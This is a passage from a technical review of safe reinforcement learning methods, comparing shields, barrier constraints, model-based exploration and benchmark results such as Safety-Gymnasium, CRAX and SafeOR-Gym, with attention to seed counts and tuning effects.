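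The algorithm first draws M complete models at random, each a possible version of the physics. Before every episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected cost stays below a slightly lowered limit in all M models. After the episode, it restricts the models to the range that the new data still allow.

The policy must also visit states where the model is uncertain, so that each episode provides new information. Once no safe policy can meet this requirement, exploration ends and the agent uses the best safe policy it can find. An agent that already learns enough by pursuing reward doesn't have to explore further.

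The safety guarantee holds if at least one of the M models is close to the true physics everywhere. If p is the probability that a random model is this close, all M models miss with probability $(1-p)^M$. To keep this below δ, the algorithm needs

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}\qquad\text{with}\qquad p\ =\ \exp\!\left(-d\left(\tfrac12B^2+\phi(\zeta)\right)\right).$$

d is the number of state variables, B limits how far the true physics can be from the initial guess, and φ(ζ) grows as the required closeness ζ gets stricter. With d = 4, B = 1, φ = 2 and δ = 0.05, M is about 66,000. Raising B to 2 increases M to about 27 million, so a better initial guess reduces the number of models needed.

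In the Gaussian-process experiments, Vignola and colleagues used 30 models to match the computing budget of ActSafe, an earlier method. Thirty models give 95% confidence only if each random model has about a 10% chance of being close to the truth everywhere. They call their formula a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

They also prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, of order

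$$C\,\frac{\gamma^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε is the accepted loss of reward and γ measures how much the data could reveal about the physics. The constant C includes the episode length. For a fixed ε, the bound in their proof grows at least with the sixth power of this length, so doubling it multiplies the bound by 64 or more. The final policy is nearly as good as the best one that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes, with a small safety margin. A better policy may exist beyond a gap that the agent cannot cross safely.

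The cart-pole task was to swing the pole up without moving the cart too far from the centre. Over five seeds, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and earned a nearly optimal return. A version that checked the limit only on the average model violated it, so accounting for the disagreement between models mattered. Each experiment took less than an hour and a half on one graphics card.

The limits the agents had to satisfy probably apply to single steps, although the paper describes them as limits on a total. According to the paper, the cost of each step is the cart's distance from the centre, and the total must stay below 1.5. In the pendulum task, the same definition would limit the sum of the angular velocities to 6. No pendulum could complete the half turn of a swing-up within that limit unless each time step lasted at least half a second.

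The experiments also differ from the theory in several ways. The cart-pole agent started with recorded data. The planner subtracted fixed penalties for violations, which discourages them but does not rule them out. The main runs drew a new random prediction at every step instead of following complete models.

Vignola and colleagues compared this shortcut with two versions that use complete models. All three scored between −275.1 and −274.8 on cart-pole. Only the version that redrew its models from the latest data after every episode exceeded the limit, and its results are consistent with a small violation in one of five seeds.

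For larger problems, they replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, for which no guarantee holds. They tested this version on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around an obstacle, choosing 60 actions per second. After initial training on 25,000 recorded steps, the car trained for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. It improved on its starting policy and kept its average cost within the limit, which allowed light contact with the obstacle. Relying on the average prediction led to higher costs during training.

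### What the designers supplied in advance

| Method | What it needs in addition to rewards and a cost limit |
|---|---|
| CPO and PPO-Lag | nothing |
| MPS and DMPS | exact equations of motion, a backup policy and an invariant set |
| Gaussian-process shield | a backup policy, an invariant set and the size of the noise and disturbances |
| SBSRL | an initial model with a known maximum error, and a policy that is safe under every model within that error |

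The Gaussian-process agent had to learn how the cart moves, but Goodall already knew the true equations and derived the backup policy from a linear approximation of them. The AROC software toolbox then computed the invariant set, taking the disturbances and noise into account. An engineer without those equations would need another way to get the backup policy and the invariant set.

On the balancing task, the backup policy alone keeps the pole upright indefinitely, which earns the full 200 points. CPO earned the same score with perfect safety and without this prior knowledge, so the prior knowledge saved samples but did not improve the final result. Mountain car is better evidence for the method, because its backup policy only holds the car at the bottom of the valley, where it earns nothing, and the 91.3 points had to come from learning.

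Goodall also tested the approach on Hopper, the one-legged robot. The backup policy was again a linear controller, designed to keep the robot standing. Goodall estimated the invariant set by testing larger and larger ellipsoids, with 256 simulations for each. This is weaker than a proof, because a policy that fails about 1% of the time could still pass all 256 simulations.

The resulting set was so small that the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable and overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot was always safe and earned 1,000 points, one for each step it stayed upright and none for moving forward. CPO earned 1,005 points with a safety probability of 0.976, while PPO-Lag earned 624 and was never safe.

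MPS and DMPS also earned exactly 1,000 points on Hopper, although they knew its exact dynamics, so a more accurate model would probably not have helped. The robot needed a backup policy that could recover from the states it passes through while hopping, and a linear controller designed to keep it standing still could not do that.

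## Simulated robot benchmarks: results, computing cost and reliability

Hopper is one of the smaller simulated robots. Researchers compare safe learning methods on a wider range of robots using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of robots and tasks with agreed rewards and costs.

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023. In the navigation tasks, a small robot reaches goals, circles a point or pushes a block while avoiding hazards, which it detects with simulated lidar. In the velocity tasks, walking and swimming robots must stay below a speed limit. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, an agent within this limit may be unsafe in up to 2.5% of steps. Training length varies widely between studies. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026)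 trained most of its agents for 1 million steps, whereas *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) used 20 million.

### Eight tasks on a graphics processor

Safety-Gymnasium runs most of its simulations on CPUs, which limits how fast an agent can collect experience. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that runs both the simulation and the learning on a GPU, with thousands of copies of a task in parallel. The benchmark has eight main tasks, each with three difficulty levels.

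| Task | What the robot does | What incurs a cost | Easiest and hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | a sphere moves from goal to goal | hazards | 12 or 20 hazards |
| Point Circle | a sphere circles a fixed point | leaving the arena, hazards | no hazards, or 2 in a smaller arena |
| Point Push | a sphere pushes a block to a goal | hazards | the goal stands still or moves |
| Humanoid Velocity | a two-legged robot moves forward | speeding | limit of 1.41 or 0.71 metres per second |
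| Humanoid Height | the same robot moves forward under a low ceiling | rising too high | limit of 1.30 or 1.00 metres |
| Spider Lift | a six-legged robot walks | putting certain feet on the ground | 2 or 4 forbidden feet |
| Walker Pathway | a two-legged robot walks along a path | stepping into hazards, falling | gaps of up to 6 or 2 metres |
| Reacher Reach | an arm with two links reaches for a target | touching hazards | 4 or 10 hazards |

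The humanoid observes 376 numbers, compared with 17 for Walker, so cutting each into ten ranges would give 10³⁷⁶ boxes.

Tomilin and colleagues trained ordinary PPO and seven safe methods for 500 million steps per run, with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. They call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below the limit. On each task and level, they rank the safe policy with the highest reward as the best.

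| Method | How it treats cost | Wins at levels 1, 2, 3 | Safe at levels 1, 2, 3 | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 1, 1, 0 | 25%, 12%, 0% | 12% |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 0, 0, 1 | 88%, 38%, 25% | 50% |
| PPO-Lag | adjustable multiplier | 2, 0, 0 | 88%, 100%, 100% | 96% |
| PPO-PID | multiplier with PID control | 0, 0, 1 | 100%, 50%, 88% | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 1, 0, 0 | 38%, 25%, 12% | 25% |
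| P3O | penalty that grows while the cost is too high | 2, 3, 3 | 62%, 75%, 75% | 71% |
| FOCOPS | trust region | 1, 2, 3 | 75%, 88%, 88% | 83% |
| CRPO | switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 1, 2, 0 | 75%, 62%, 38% | 58% |

PPO-Lag was the safest method, but its reward was often low. On the hardest level of Point Goal, it got a reward of 7, while P3O got 56 within the same limit. P3O had the most wins, with 8 out of 24, followed by FOCOPS with 6.

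A policy can be safe without being useful. FOCOPS had 20 safe results, but nine of them come from Walker Pathway, Humanoid Velocity and Spider Lift, where it barely learned to walk. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, the five methods that stayed within the safety limit earned rewards of 0.1 or less, and P3O's 0.1 counted as a win.

Some of the limits also did not test safety. On the easiest level of Humanoid Height and the two easier levels of Walker Pathway, PPO ended up within the limit even though it does not take the cost into account.

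Other results depended on small differences in cost. FOCOPS had the highest reward on the easiest level of Point Goal, but its average cost was 25.1, just above the limit of 25, so PPO-Lag won. PPO-Lag, PPO-PID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO had 27 unsafe results, 20 of which exceeded the limit by no more than 2 units. If a 2-unit excess were allowed, PPO-PID would be safe in every case instead of 79%, and CRPO would have five wins instead of three.

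The ranking also reflects how well each method learns in general. On the middle level of Point Goal, FOCOPS scored 73 while staying within the limit. PPO scored only 30 even though it did not have to avoid the hazards, so its policy must have been far from optimal.

### Faster steps, not fewer

Tomilin and colleagues compared the speed of CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on three tasks that exist in both. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies of a task, but it peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task, and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second on Humanoid Velocity and about a million on the other two tasks. These speeds are 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak speeds, slightly less than the "up to 200x" in the paper's abstract.

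A PPO run of 500 million steps on Reacher Reach took 13 minutes. The same number of steps would take 7 to 46 hours at Safety-Gymnasium's speeds. The whole comparison of eight methods took two weeks on a single H100 graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. Based on the number of runs, it would have taken longer, since 1,920 runs of 500 million steps take about a year and a half at 20,000 steps per second.

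Faster simulation shortens the time per sample but doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. The humanoid acts every 0.015 seconds, so 500 million steps on a physical robot would take 87 days without a break. The spider acts every 0.05 seconds and would need 289 days. Fast simulation may also encourage researchers to use more samples. Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 25 times as many steps as Wagner and colleagues, and they made the tasks harder because CRAX is fast enough for such long training.

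Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lag on a nearly identical task in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, in which a four-legged robot moves under a speed limit. Across ten seeds, the agents earned a reward of about 3,000 in both benchmarks after 2 million steps, and their safety cost fluctuated around its limit. The reward levelled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues do not claim that CRAX needs fewer samples, because the simulators handle contact with the ground differently and the PPO implementations also differ.

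Training on easier levels first can improve results without more samples. Tomilin and colleagues divided the training steps equally among the three levels, from easiest to hardest, instead of using them all on the hardest. This improved results on the hardest level of Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, and for most methods on Reacher Reach, but not on Point Goal.

### Violations during training

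The table of wins describes only the final policies. To compare safety during training, Tomilin and colleagues applied the strict count of violations to a neural network. They averaged over the whole run the amount by which the cost exceeded 25, counting periods below 25 as zero.

P3O learned faster than PPO-Lag and PPO-PID on five of the eight easiest levels, but it violated the cost limit most on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, it exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 per episode, so its average cost was at least double the limit. Episodes last up to 2,000 steps, so a run of 500 million steps has at least 250,000 episodes, and the total excess was more than 6 million units of cost. P3O's final policy counted as safe because its cost of 19 was within the limit.

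PPO-PID exceeded the limit less than PPO-Lag on every task where either exceeded it, as PID control is meant to ensure. PPO-Lag, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS all had noticeable violations on Point Push and Point Circle because the agents had to learn which actions were unsafe by trying them.

### Learning from images

Tomilin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with PPO, PPO-Lag, P3O and FOCOPS, using 64×64-pixel images as input. The images came from a camera either mounted on the robot or filming it from outside. On five of the eight tasks, no agent learned anything useful from images, even at the easiest level. This included PPO, which ignores the constraint, so the difficulty on these tasks was learning to act at all, not satisfying the constraint.

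On Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, every method earned less reward with images from the robot's own camera than with the usual list of numbers, and still less with images from the outside camera. With the outside view, no method learned to push the block. Results also varied more between seeds, and the agents had more trouble staying within the cost limit.

The agents received one frame at a time, and a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. This may explain part of the failure, especially on tasks where the robot has to balance or obey a speed limit.

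### Tasks where no violation is acceptable

Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, because a limit of 25 makes little sense if every unit of cost is a collision with a person. A limit of zero causes problems for both main families of learning methods.

When the cost limit is zero, a Lagrangian method's multiplier can rise but never fall, because the cost can't go below the limit. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too high, the agent remains overcautious.

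CPO often cannot reach a safety limit of zero in one update, and it then ignores the reward. Suppose a robot earns its reward in a room where one of two moves is dangerous. It should enter the room and make the other move. But while the robot still sometimes makes the dangerous move, entering the room less often also reduces how often that happens. Wagner and colleagues show that in a small problem of this kind, CPO never increases the probability of entering and so never finds the best safe policy.

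Their method, SB-TRPO, asks for only part of the possible cost reduction in each update. If c* is the lowest expected cost within reach of the trust region, the new policy π′ must satisfy

$$V_c^{\pi'}\ \le\ V_c^{\pi}-\beta\left(V_c^{\pi}-c^{*}\right).$$

With β = 0.75, a current cost of 20 and a lowest reachable cost of 12, the new cost may be at most 14. Within that limit, the agent tries to increase the reward. In practice, it computes one update that would raise reward the most and another that would cut cost the most, then combines them, giving the cost update just enough weight to meet the limit.

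Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest possible value. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best possible at that cost. A neural network with estimated updates has no such guarantee.

SB-TRPO was compared with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of zero throughout. The safety probability is the share of episodes without a violation. The safe reward is the average reward over all episodes, with unsafe episodes counted as zero. The table shows six of the methods on two of the harder tasks, in which a sphere or a car moves between goals.

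| Method | Point Goal, safety probability | Point Goal, safe reward | Car Goal, safety probability | Car Goal, safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.47 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| FOCOPS | 0.34 | 2.2 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| CPO | 0.86 | −1.3 | 0.82 | −0.73 |
| C-TRPO, a variant of CPO | 0.88 | −2.2 | 0.89 | −1.9 |

SB-TRPO offers the best compromise between safety and task performance here, but about a third of its episodes still contain a violation. CPO and C-TRPO were safe more often, but their agents failed at the task and still had a violation in at least one episode in ten. Results were better on easier tasks, such as a version of Hopper with a speed limit, where SB-TRPO and CPO both had a safety probability of 1.0 and earned similar rewards.

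SB-TRPO's average cost was 18 on both goal tasks, which would count as safe under the usual limit of 25. All of this cost came from about a third of the episodes, so those episodes averaged more than 50.

Varying β between 0.6 and 0.9 traded reward for safety almost linearly, so no value achieved both high reward and near-perfect safety. Wagner and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining gap comes from noisy estimates and from costs that occur too rarely to learn from. They recommend further safeguards when the agent is in use.

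SB-TRPO can also run without training networks to estimate future reward and cost, which reduced computation by more than a factor of ten. With a small change in β, the version with those networks achieved about the same balance of reward and safety as the version without them.

### Planning problems outside robotics

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of nine environments for industrial planning problems, such as running power stations or scheduling a chemical plant. The paper tests eight safe methods. For the deterministic problems, optimisation software can compute the best reward that satisfies every constraint, so the experimenters can compare each agent's reward with the optimum, as they can on a small grid.

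A problem counts here as reasonably solved if an agent earns a reward within 35% of the best reward and keeps its cost below 25. At least one method reasonably solved five of the eight cases in the main comparison, including inventory management, maintenance scheduling and battery control in a power grid. TRPO-Lag did best overall, but it reasonably solved only three cases and stayed within the cost limit in five.

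No method reasonably solved the other three cases, which were blending liquids to meet quality requirements and two versions of scheduling a chemical plant. A planning problem can be hard for these methods even with few actions. The simpler plant has three tasks, so the agent chooses only three numbers at each step, compared with the humanoid's 17 torques.

The difficulty probably comes from sudden jumps in the effect of an action. For example, a reactor that needs at least 10 tonnes of material to start will run with 10.1 tonnes but produce nothing with 9.9. The methods adjust a policy in small steps and rely on small changes having small effects. The output of a batch also arrives several steps later, which makes it hard to tell which decision caused a shortage. Ramanujam and colleagues observed slow learning on the scheduling problems and large swings in reward and cost on the blending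 problem.

The training results could also be misleading about how safe a policy was. For P3O and FOCOPS on maintenance scheduling, the cost of the tested policy differed from the cost at the end of training by more than 100 units and more than 30%.

### How many seeds a ranking needs

Two training runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different policies. To measure the effect on rankings, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average final reward and cost. The interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

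With the ten seeds of the main comparison, the interval extended about 5% of the mean to either side on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway, P3O won with 9,137 points, ahead of PPO-Sauté with 9,095 and PPO-Lag with 8,974, so another ten seeds could easily produce a different winner. In five of the 24 cases, the winner led the next safe method by less than 4%.

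A small number of seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. An average over three seeds can also be far off. On the easiest level of Reacher Reach, P3O averaged 99 points over ten seeds in the main comparison, but only 31 over three seeds in a separate experiment with apparently the same settings.

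Tomilin and colleagues conclude that more than five seeds add little on most tasks. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set a much higher standard. They ran each of eight general reinforcement learning algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic problems, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then drew small samples from these runs, treated each as a separate study, and checked how often its confidence intervals missed the true averages.

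Depending on the weighting of the problems, the confidence intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds per algorithm and problem. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, unless one was clearly better than the rest. The two studies measure different things, since an interval can stop shrinking noticeably after five seeds and still be too wide to separate two methods, or miss the true average too often.

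Jordan and colleagues did not test safe methods. Ranking safe methods requires estimating safety cost as well as reward, so it is unlikely to need fewer seeds. The CRAX comparison would take about 20 weeks on one H100 with 100 seeds, and almost four years with 1,000. On Safety-Gymnasium, 100 seeds would take about a decade.

Because ranking algorithms takes so much computing, Jordan and colleagues recommend more experiments that explain how an algorithm works. These can be small, such as grid experiments that change one feature at a time. In their survey of NeurIPS 2022 papers, 91% of the non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers compared performance, but only 35% included an experiment to explain how an algorithm works.

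### One setting changes the order

Running more seeds does not fix a comparison that uses poor settings for some of the methods. In their main comparison, Tomilin and colleagues set PPO's limit on changes to an action's probability to 30%, following an earlier program for robots without constraints. They then tried lower values on three tasks. The table shows the rewards on the easiest level of Point Push after 300 million steps, averaged over three seeds.

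| Method | Limit of 30% | Limit of 20% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 25 | 75 | 81 |
| PPO-PID | 31 | 75 | 81 |
| P3O | 34 | 67 | 82 |
| FOCOPS | 50 | does not use this limit | does not use this limit |

FOCOPS was clearly the best of the four methods with a 30% limit and the worst with a 10% limit. All costs stayed between 24 and 26, so the other methods' extra reward did not come from being less safe. With the 10% limit, PPO-Lag earned more than the 64.5 points of unconstrained PPO in the main comparison, where PPO had a 30% limit and an average cost of 228.

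Three seeds are few for such a noisy task, but the improvement is large and consistent across the three methods. FOCOPS also improves with tuning, reaching 71 points in a longer run with a weaker penalty on changes to the policy. It did best on Point Push at every level of the main comparison, but this may be due more to its competitors' settings than to how it handles cost.

### Same settings, different results

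Tetteh and Fleming added a bonus to PPO-Lag in a driving simulator, based on how well views of the road matched descriptions of good and bad driving. They scored the matches with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image fits a text. They called an episode catastrophic if its cost was more than four times the limit of 25. With the bonus, the share of catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest setting (ten seeds) but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest (three seeds).

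Tetteh and Fleming also trained a second set of agents with effectively the same configuration. The shares of catastrophic episodes in the two sets differed by 7 to 8 percentage points in each of the three settings. On the four seeds that both sets used in the hardest setting, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the 12.2-point improvement from the bonus, so using the same seed was not enough to reproduce a result. They consider the direction of the improvement detectable but its size imprecise.

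Whether the bonus appeared to help or harm could depend on which version of PPO-Lag it was compared with. On a Safety-Gymnasium race track, 8.0% of episodes were catastrophic for agents with the bonus. The rate was 2.5% for a version of PPO-Lag with closely matched settings and 18.3% for another version with a different initial multiplier and number of updates.

Neither comparison is much evidence about safe driving, because none of the agents Tetteh and Fleming tested on the track completed the first of its seven stages. Across six groups of agents, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance driven, so the agents with the lowest costs were mostly those that drove the least.

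## Keeping guarantees and saving samples in higher dimensions and on physical robots

In the benchmarks, the agents with the lowest costs often barely moved. Goodall's Gaussian-process shield had a similar effect on Hopper, where it could certify so few states as recoverable that it overrode every action. To be useful on a robot with many joints, a shield must certify a large region of states, but the grids used for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability are too large to store for such a robot.

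### A simulated retreat instead of a grid

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid the grid with a method called PS2-RL. The designer first proves that a simple linear controller keeps the system inside the base set, a small region around a resting point such as a quadrotor's hovering position. A neural network, the safe-arrival policy, then learns to bring the system into the base set from farther away. The two controllers together form the backup policy.

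Before each action, the software simulates the backup policy from the current state. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the base set after a fixed time, the state is recoverable. The recoverable states form an invariant set, which the software doesn't have to compute in full because it checks one path at a time.

Bastani's model predictive shielding (MPS) runs a similar simulation, then either accepts the proposed action or switches to the backup policy. PS2-RL instead changes the action only as much as necessary. It uses barrier constraints, which limit how quickly the safety margin may shrink. If m is the margin at some point of the simulated path and α is a positive number, the action must satisfy

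$$\frac{dm}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha\,m .$$

The car in the earlier example drives at 12 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. At distance d from the wall and speed v, full braking would stop it with a margin of $m=d-v^2/12$. An acceleration of a changes this margin at a rate of $-v(1+a/6)$. The table shows what the constraint allows at 12 metres per second with α = 1 per second.

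| Distance to the wall | Margin | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 12 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 18 m | 6 m | −3 m/s² |
| 15 m | 3 m | −4.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

Bastani's shield brakes the car only at the last moment, whereas the barrier constraint brakes it earlier and more gently. A larger α delays the braking.

The point with the smallest margin can change from moment to moment, so PS2-RL applies the constraint at many points along the path and once more to the arrival in the base set. This requires computing how a small change in the current state would shift every later point.

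If the equations of motion are linear in the action, each constraint is a linear inequality. The software then looks for the permitted action closest to the one the task policy proposed. Minimising a squared distance under linear inequalities is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. The quadrotor's program has four variables (the thrust and three rotation rates) and 110 inequalities. In a recoverable state, the program always has a solution because the backup policy's action satisfies every constraint.

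The safe-arrival policy needs no proof. If it is poor, fewer simulated retreats succeed and the certified region shrinks, but every state in that region is still recoverable. During training, the policy receives a reward of $\beta^N$ for reaching the base set safely in N steps, with β slightly below 1, and nothing if it fails. With β = 0.98, it receives 0.82 for arriving in 10 steps and 0.36 for arriving in 50, so it learns to retreat quickly. Faster retreats let it reach the base set from more states in the available time.

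The task policy then trains with the quadratic program as the last layer of its network. The training algorithm can compute gradients through this layer, so the policy learns to account for the corrections.

### What the guarantee achieved, and what it took

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated systems, each with a target path that leaves the safe region. The unicycle is a simple steered vehicle with three state variables (lateral position, speed and heading). It has to follow a wave that swings 2.5 metres to either side while staying within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre. The quadrotor has ten state variables and has to follow a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres while staying below a 3-metre ceiling.

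The table gives the typical tracking error over ten seeds and the share of safe episodes among 10,000 tests.

| Method | Unicycle, lateral error | Safe episodes | Quadrotor, position error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| MPS | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| SAC with a high fixed penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
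| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

The wave extends outside the lane, so no safe vehicle can follow it exactly. A vehicle that tracked it perfectly up to the lane's edge and then stayed there would have an error of about 0.35 metres over whole waves, so PS2-RL has limited room to improve on its 0.53 metres. The Lagrangian agent matched PS2-RL's error only by leaving the lane in most episodes, though unlike PS2-RL it was not given the equations of motion.

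Most of the gain over the hand-designed backup policy comes from the larger certified region. On the unicycle, the learned backup policy could recover from 33% of the tested states, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one. On the quadrotor, the figures were 84% and 60%. When Yun and colleagues allowed three seconds for the unicycle's retreat instead of one, the region covered 98% of the states classified as safe by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability at a speed of 5 metres per second. Comparing against Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is practical here only because the unicycle has few dimensions.

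The task policy did not learn to be safe on its own, so the final layer has to stay on whenever the machine runs. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from a trained quadrotor policy, the quadrotor broke through the ceiling in every episode, by up to half a metre on average. Adding the layer only after training kept every episode safe, but training with it reduced the position error by 45%.

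All times in the next table are for a single V100 graphics processor. In the last column, the quadrotor also had to stay between two walls, which it did in all 10,000 episodes.

| | Unicycle | Quadrotor | Quadrotor with walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Training the safe-arrival policy | 842 s | 2,409 s | 2,594 s |
| Training the task policy | 4.35 hours | 12.75 hours | 14.38 hours |
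| Computing one action | 0.34 ms | 0.62 ms | 0.82 ms |

Going from 3 to 10 dimensions roughly tripled the training time, whereas the number of points in a grid with 100 per dimension would have grown by a factor of 10¹⁴. Two systems that also differ in other ways aren't enough to establish a trend. According to Yun and colleagues, the time to compute how the path shifts grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so this step would take about eight times as long with 20 dimensions as with 10. Adding the two walls nearly tripled the number of inequalities, to 312, but increased the time per action by only about a third.

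The computation times per action are short enough for fast control, though a small drone would have to run the same calculation on a much weaker computer.

PS2-RL's guarantee requires an exact model without random disturbances, a certified base set, a starting state from which the backup policy can recover, and actions frequent enough that the system stays safe between them. Yun and colleagues say a simulator that supplies derivatives could replace the written equations, but leave this for future work. A learned backup policy might help on Hopper, where Goodall's linear controller could only keep the robot standing. But neither of PS2-RL's test systems has feet that strike the ground, and such impacts change a robot's motion abruptly.

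### Learning the shield and the model together

Without known equations, a shield has to rely on a learned model, which is accurate only where there is enough data. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train the shield to keep the agent where the model is reliable. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, predicts the next state with seven neural networks, whose predictions agree where training data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce. The software treats a state and action as certain if the remaining uncertainty is below a threshold.

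The shield, which the paper calls a safety filter, trains entirely inside this model. It earns 1 point for each step that is both safe and certain. If it leaves either the safe region or the certain region, it loses 100 points and the simulated run ends.

In each training cycle that follows, the software fits the model to all the data so far, trains a new shield inside the model, and lets the task policy collect 40,000 steps in the real environment with that shield in place. The new data make the model reliable in more places, so the next shield can be less restrictive.

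The cart-pole task shows why this expansion matters. The track ends 4.8 units from the centre, and the cart has to reach a goal at 4.1 without tilting the pole more than about 24 degrees. The initial data come from near the centre, so the first shield keeps the cart away from the goal. Later shields let it move closer.

For each state, the shield makes a straight cut through the range of actions and forbids everything on one side. Its output is a vector of length less than 1, whose direction sets the direction of the cut and whose length sets how much the cut removes. On cart-pole, where a push can have any value from −1 to 1, an output of 0.25 permits pushes of at least −0.5, an output of 0.75 permits those of at least 0.5, and an output of −0.75 permits those of −0.5 or less.

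A small penalty on the arrow's length discourages the shield from forbidding more than necessary. An earlier method, DH-RL, learned the coefficients of the cut directly, so many different outputs described the same cut, and others described cuts that missed the range of actions. When Eisele and colleagues used those coefficients in Dyna-SAuR instead of the arrow, it could not learn a reliable shield.

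### Does the shield prevent 99 failures in 100?

Eisele and colleagues report that Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than each of three other methods, averaged over ten seeds. They tested it on cart-pole and on the 17-dimensional Walker, whose body had to stay between 0.8 and 1.2 metres high. The upper limit requires foresight, because a robot that has jumped too hard can do nothing in the air to stay below 1.2 metres.

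On cart-pole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed, so the claim holds even if a baseline fails only about 100 times. For Walker, the paper plots the failures as a curve on a logarithmic scale.

The baselines make a large difference easier to achieve, because none of them tries to avoid every failure from the start. Infoprop-Dyna learns a similar model but ignores safety, PPO-Lag limits the average cost, and DH-RL learns its shield from failures in the environment itself. Another shield based on a learned model, such as Goodall's, would have been harder to beat, at least on cart-pole.

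The count also excludes failures from an initial phase. Dyna-SAuR received 30,000 steps of initial data on cart-pole and 4 million on Walker, all collected without safety constraints. PPO-Lag and DH-RL trained for the same number of steps before their failures were counted. This gives the methods an equal start, but it can make the ratio greatly overstate the difference in total harm.

For example, 30,000 cart-pole steps contain at least 60 episodes, because no episode lasts more than 500 steps. Suppose two methods each had 60 failures in this initial phase, followed by 1 failure for one method and 100 for the other. The counted failures differ by a factor of 100, but the totals, 61 and 160, differ by a factor of less than 3.

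An engineer who already has suitable recordings can reasonably ignore past failures, but ordinary operating records may not be suitable. Eisele and colleagues collected their initial data by adding noise to a stabilising controller on cart-pole and to a partly trained agent on Walker, and by replacing every second action with a random one, which few operators would do with an expensive robot.

Walker needed so much more data because the data must cover the effects of every action the shield permits, not just the one the robot is likely to take. If five values per joint were enough, cart-pole would have 5 actions to check in each state, and Walker, with its six joints, would have 5⁶, or 15,625.

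The results on Walker also suggest that the certain region grows slowly in high dimensions. Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward as PPO-Lag on Walker, but its reward stagnated, and Infoprop-Dyna earned more on both tasks. A run took about 24 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and training a single shield took about 7 hours. If that time is typical, only about three cycles fit in a run, or 120,000 shielded steps after 4 million unshielded ones. Eisele and colleagues name exploration in high dimensions as a limitation.

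Dyna-SAuR has no proof of safety on the real system. In a cart-pole test, every prediction in the certain region was within 0.01 of the true next state. The test covered only single-step predictions on two slices of a four-dimensional problem, and small errors can add up over a long run.

### Barriers built on a learned model

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned model with barrier constraints. It trains several networks on recorded data before the agent starts to act. It forces each network to predict motion that is linear in the action, so a quadratic program can again find the smallest correction that satisfies the constraint.

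The constraint uses a pessimistic prediction, set a chosen number of standard deviations below the networks' average prediction. If no action satisfies the constraint, the program can relax it at a high penalty. The agent therefore always gets an action, but a relaxed constraint only keeps it in a larger set that includes some unsafe states. PS2-RL doesn't need to relax its constraints, because in a recoverable state the backup action always satisfies them.

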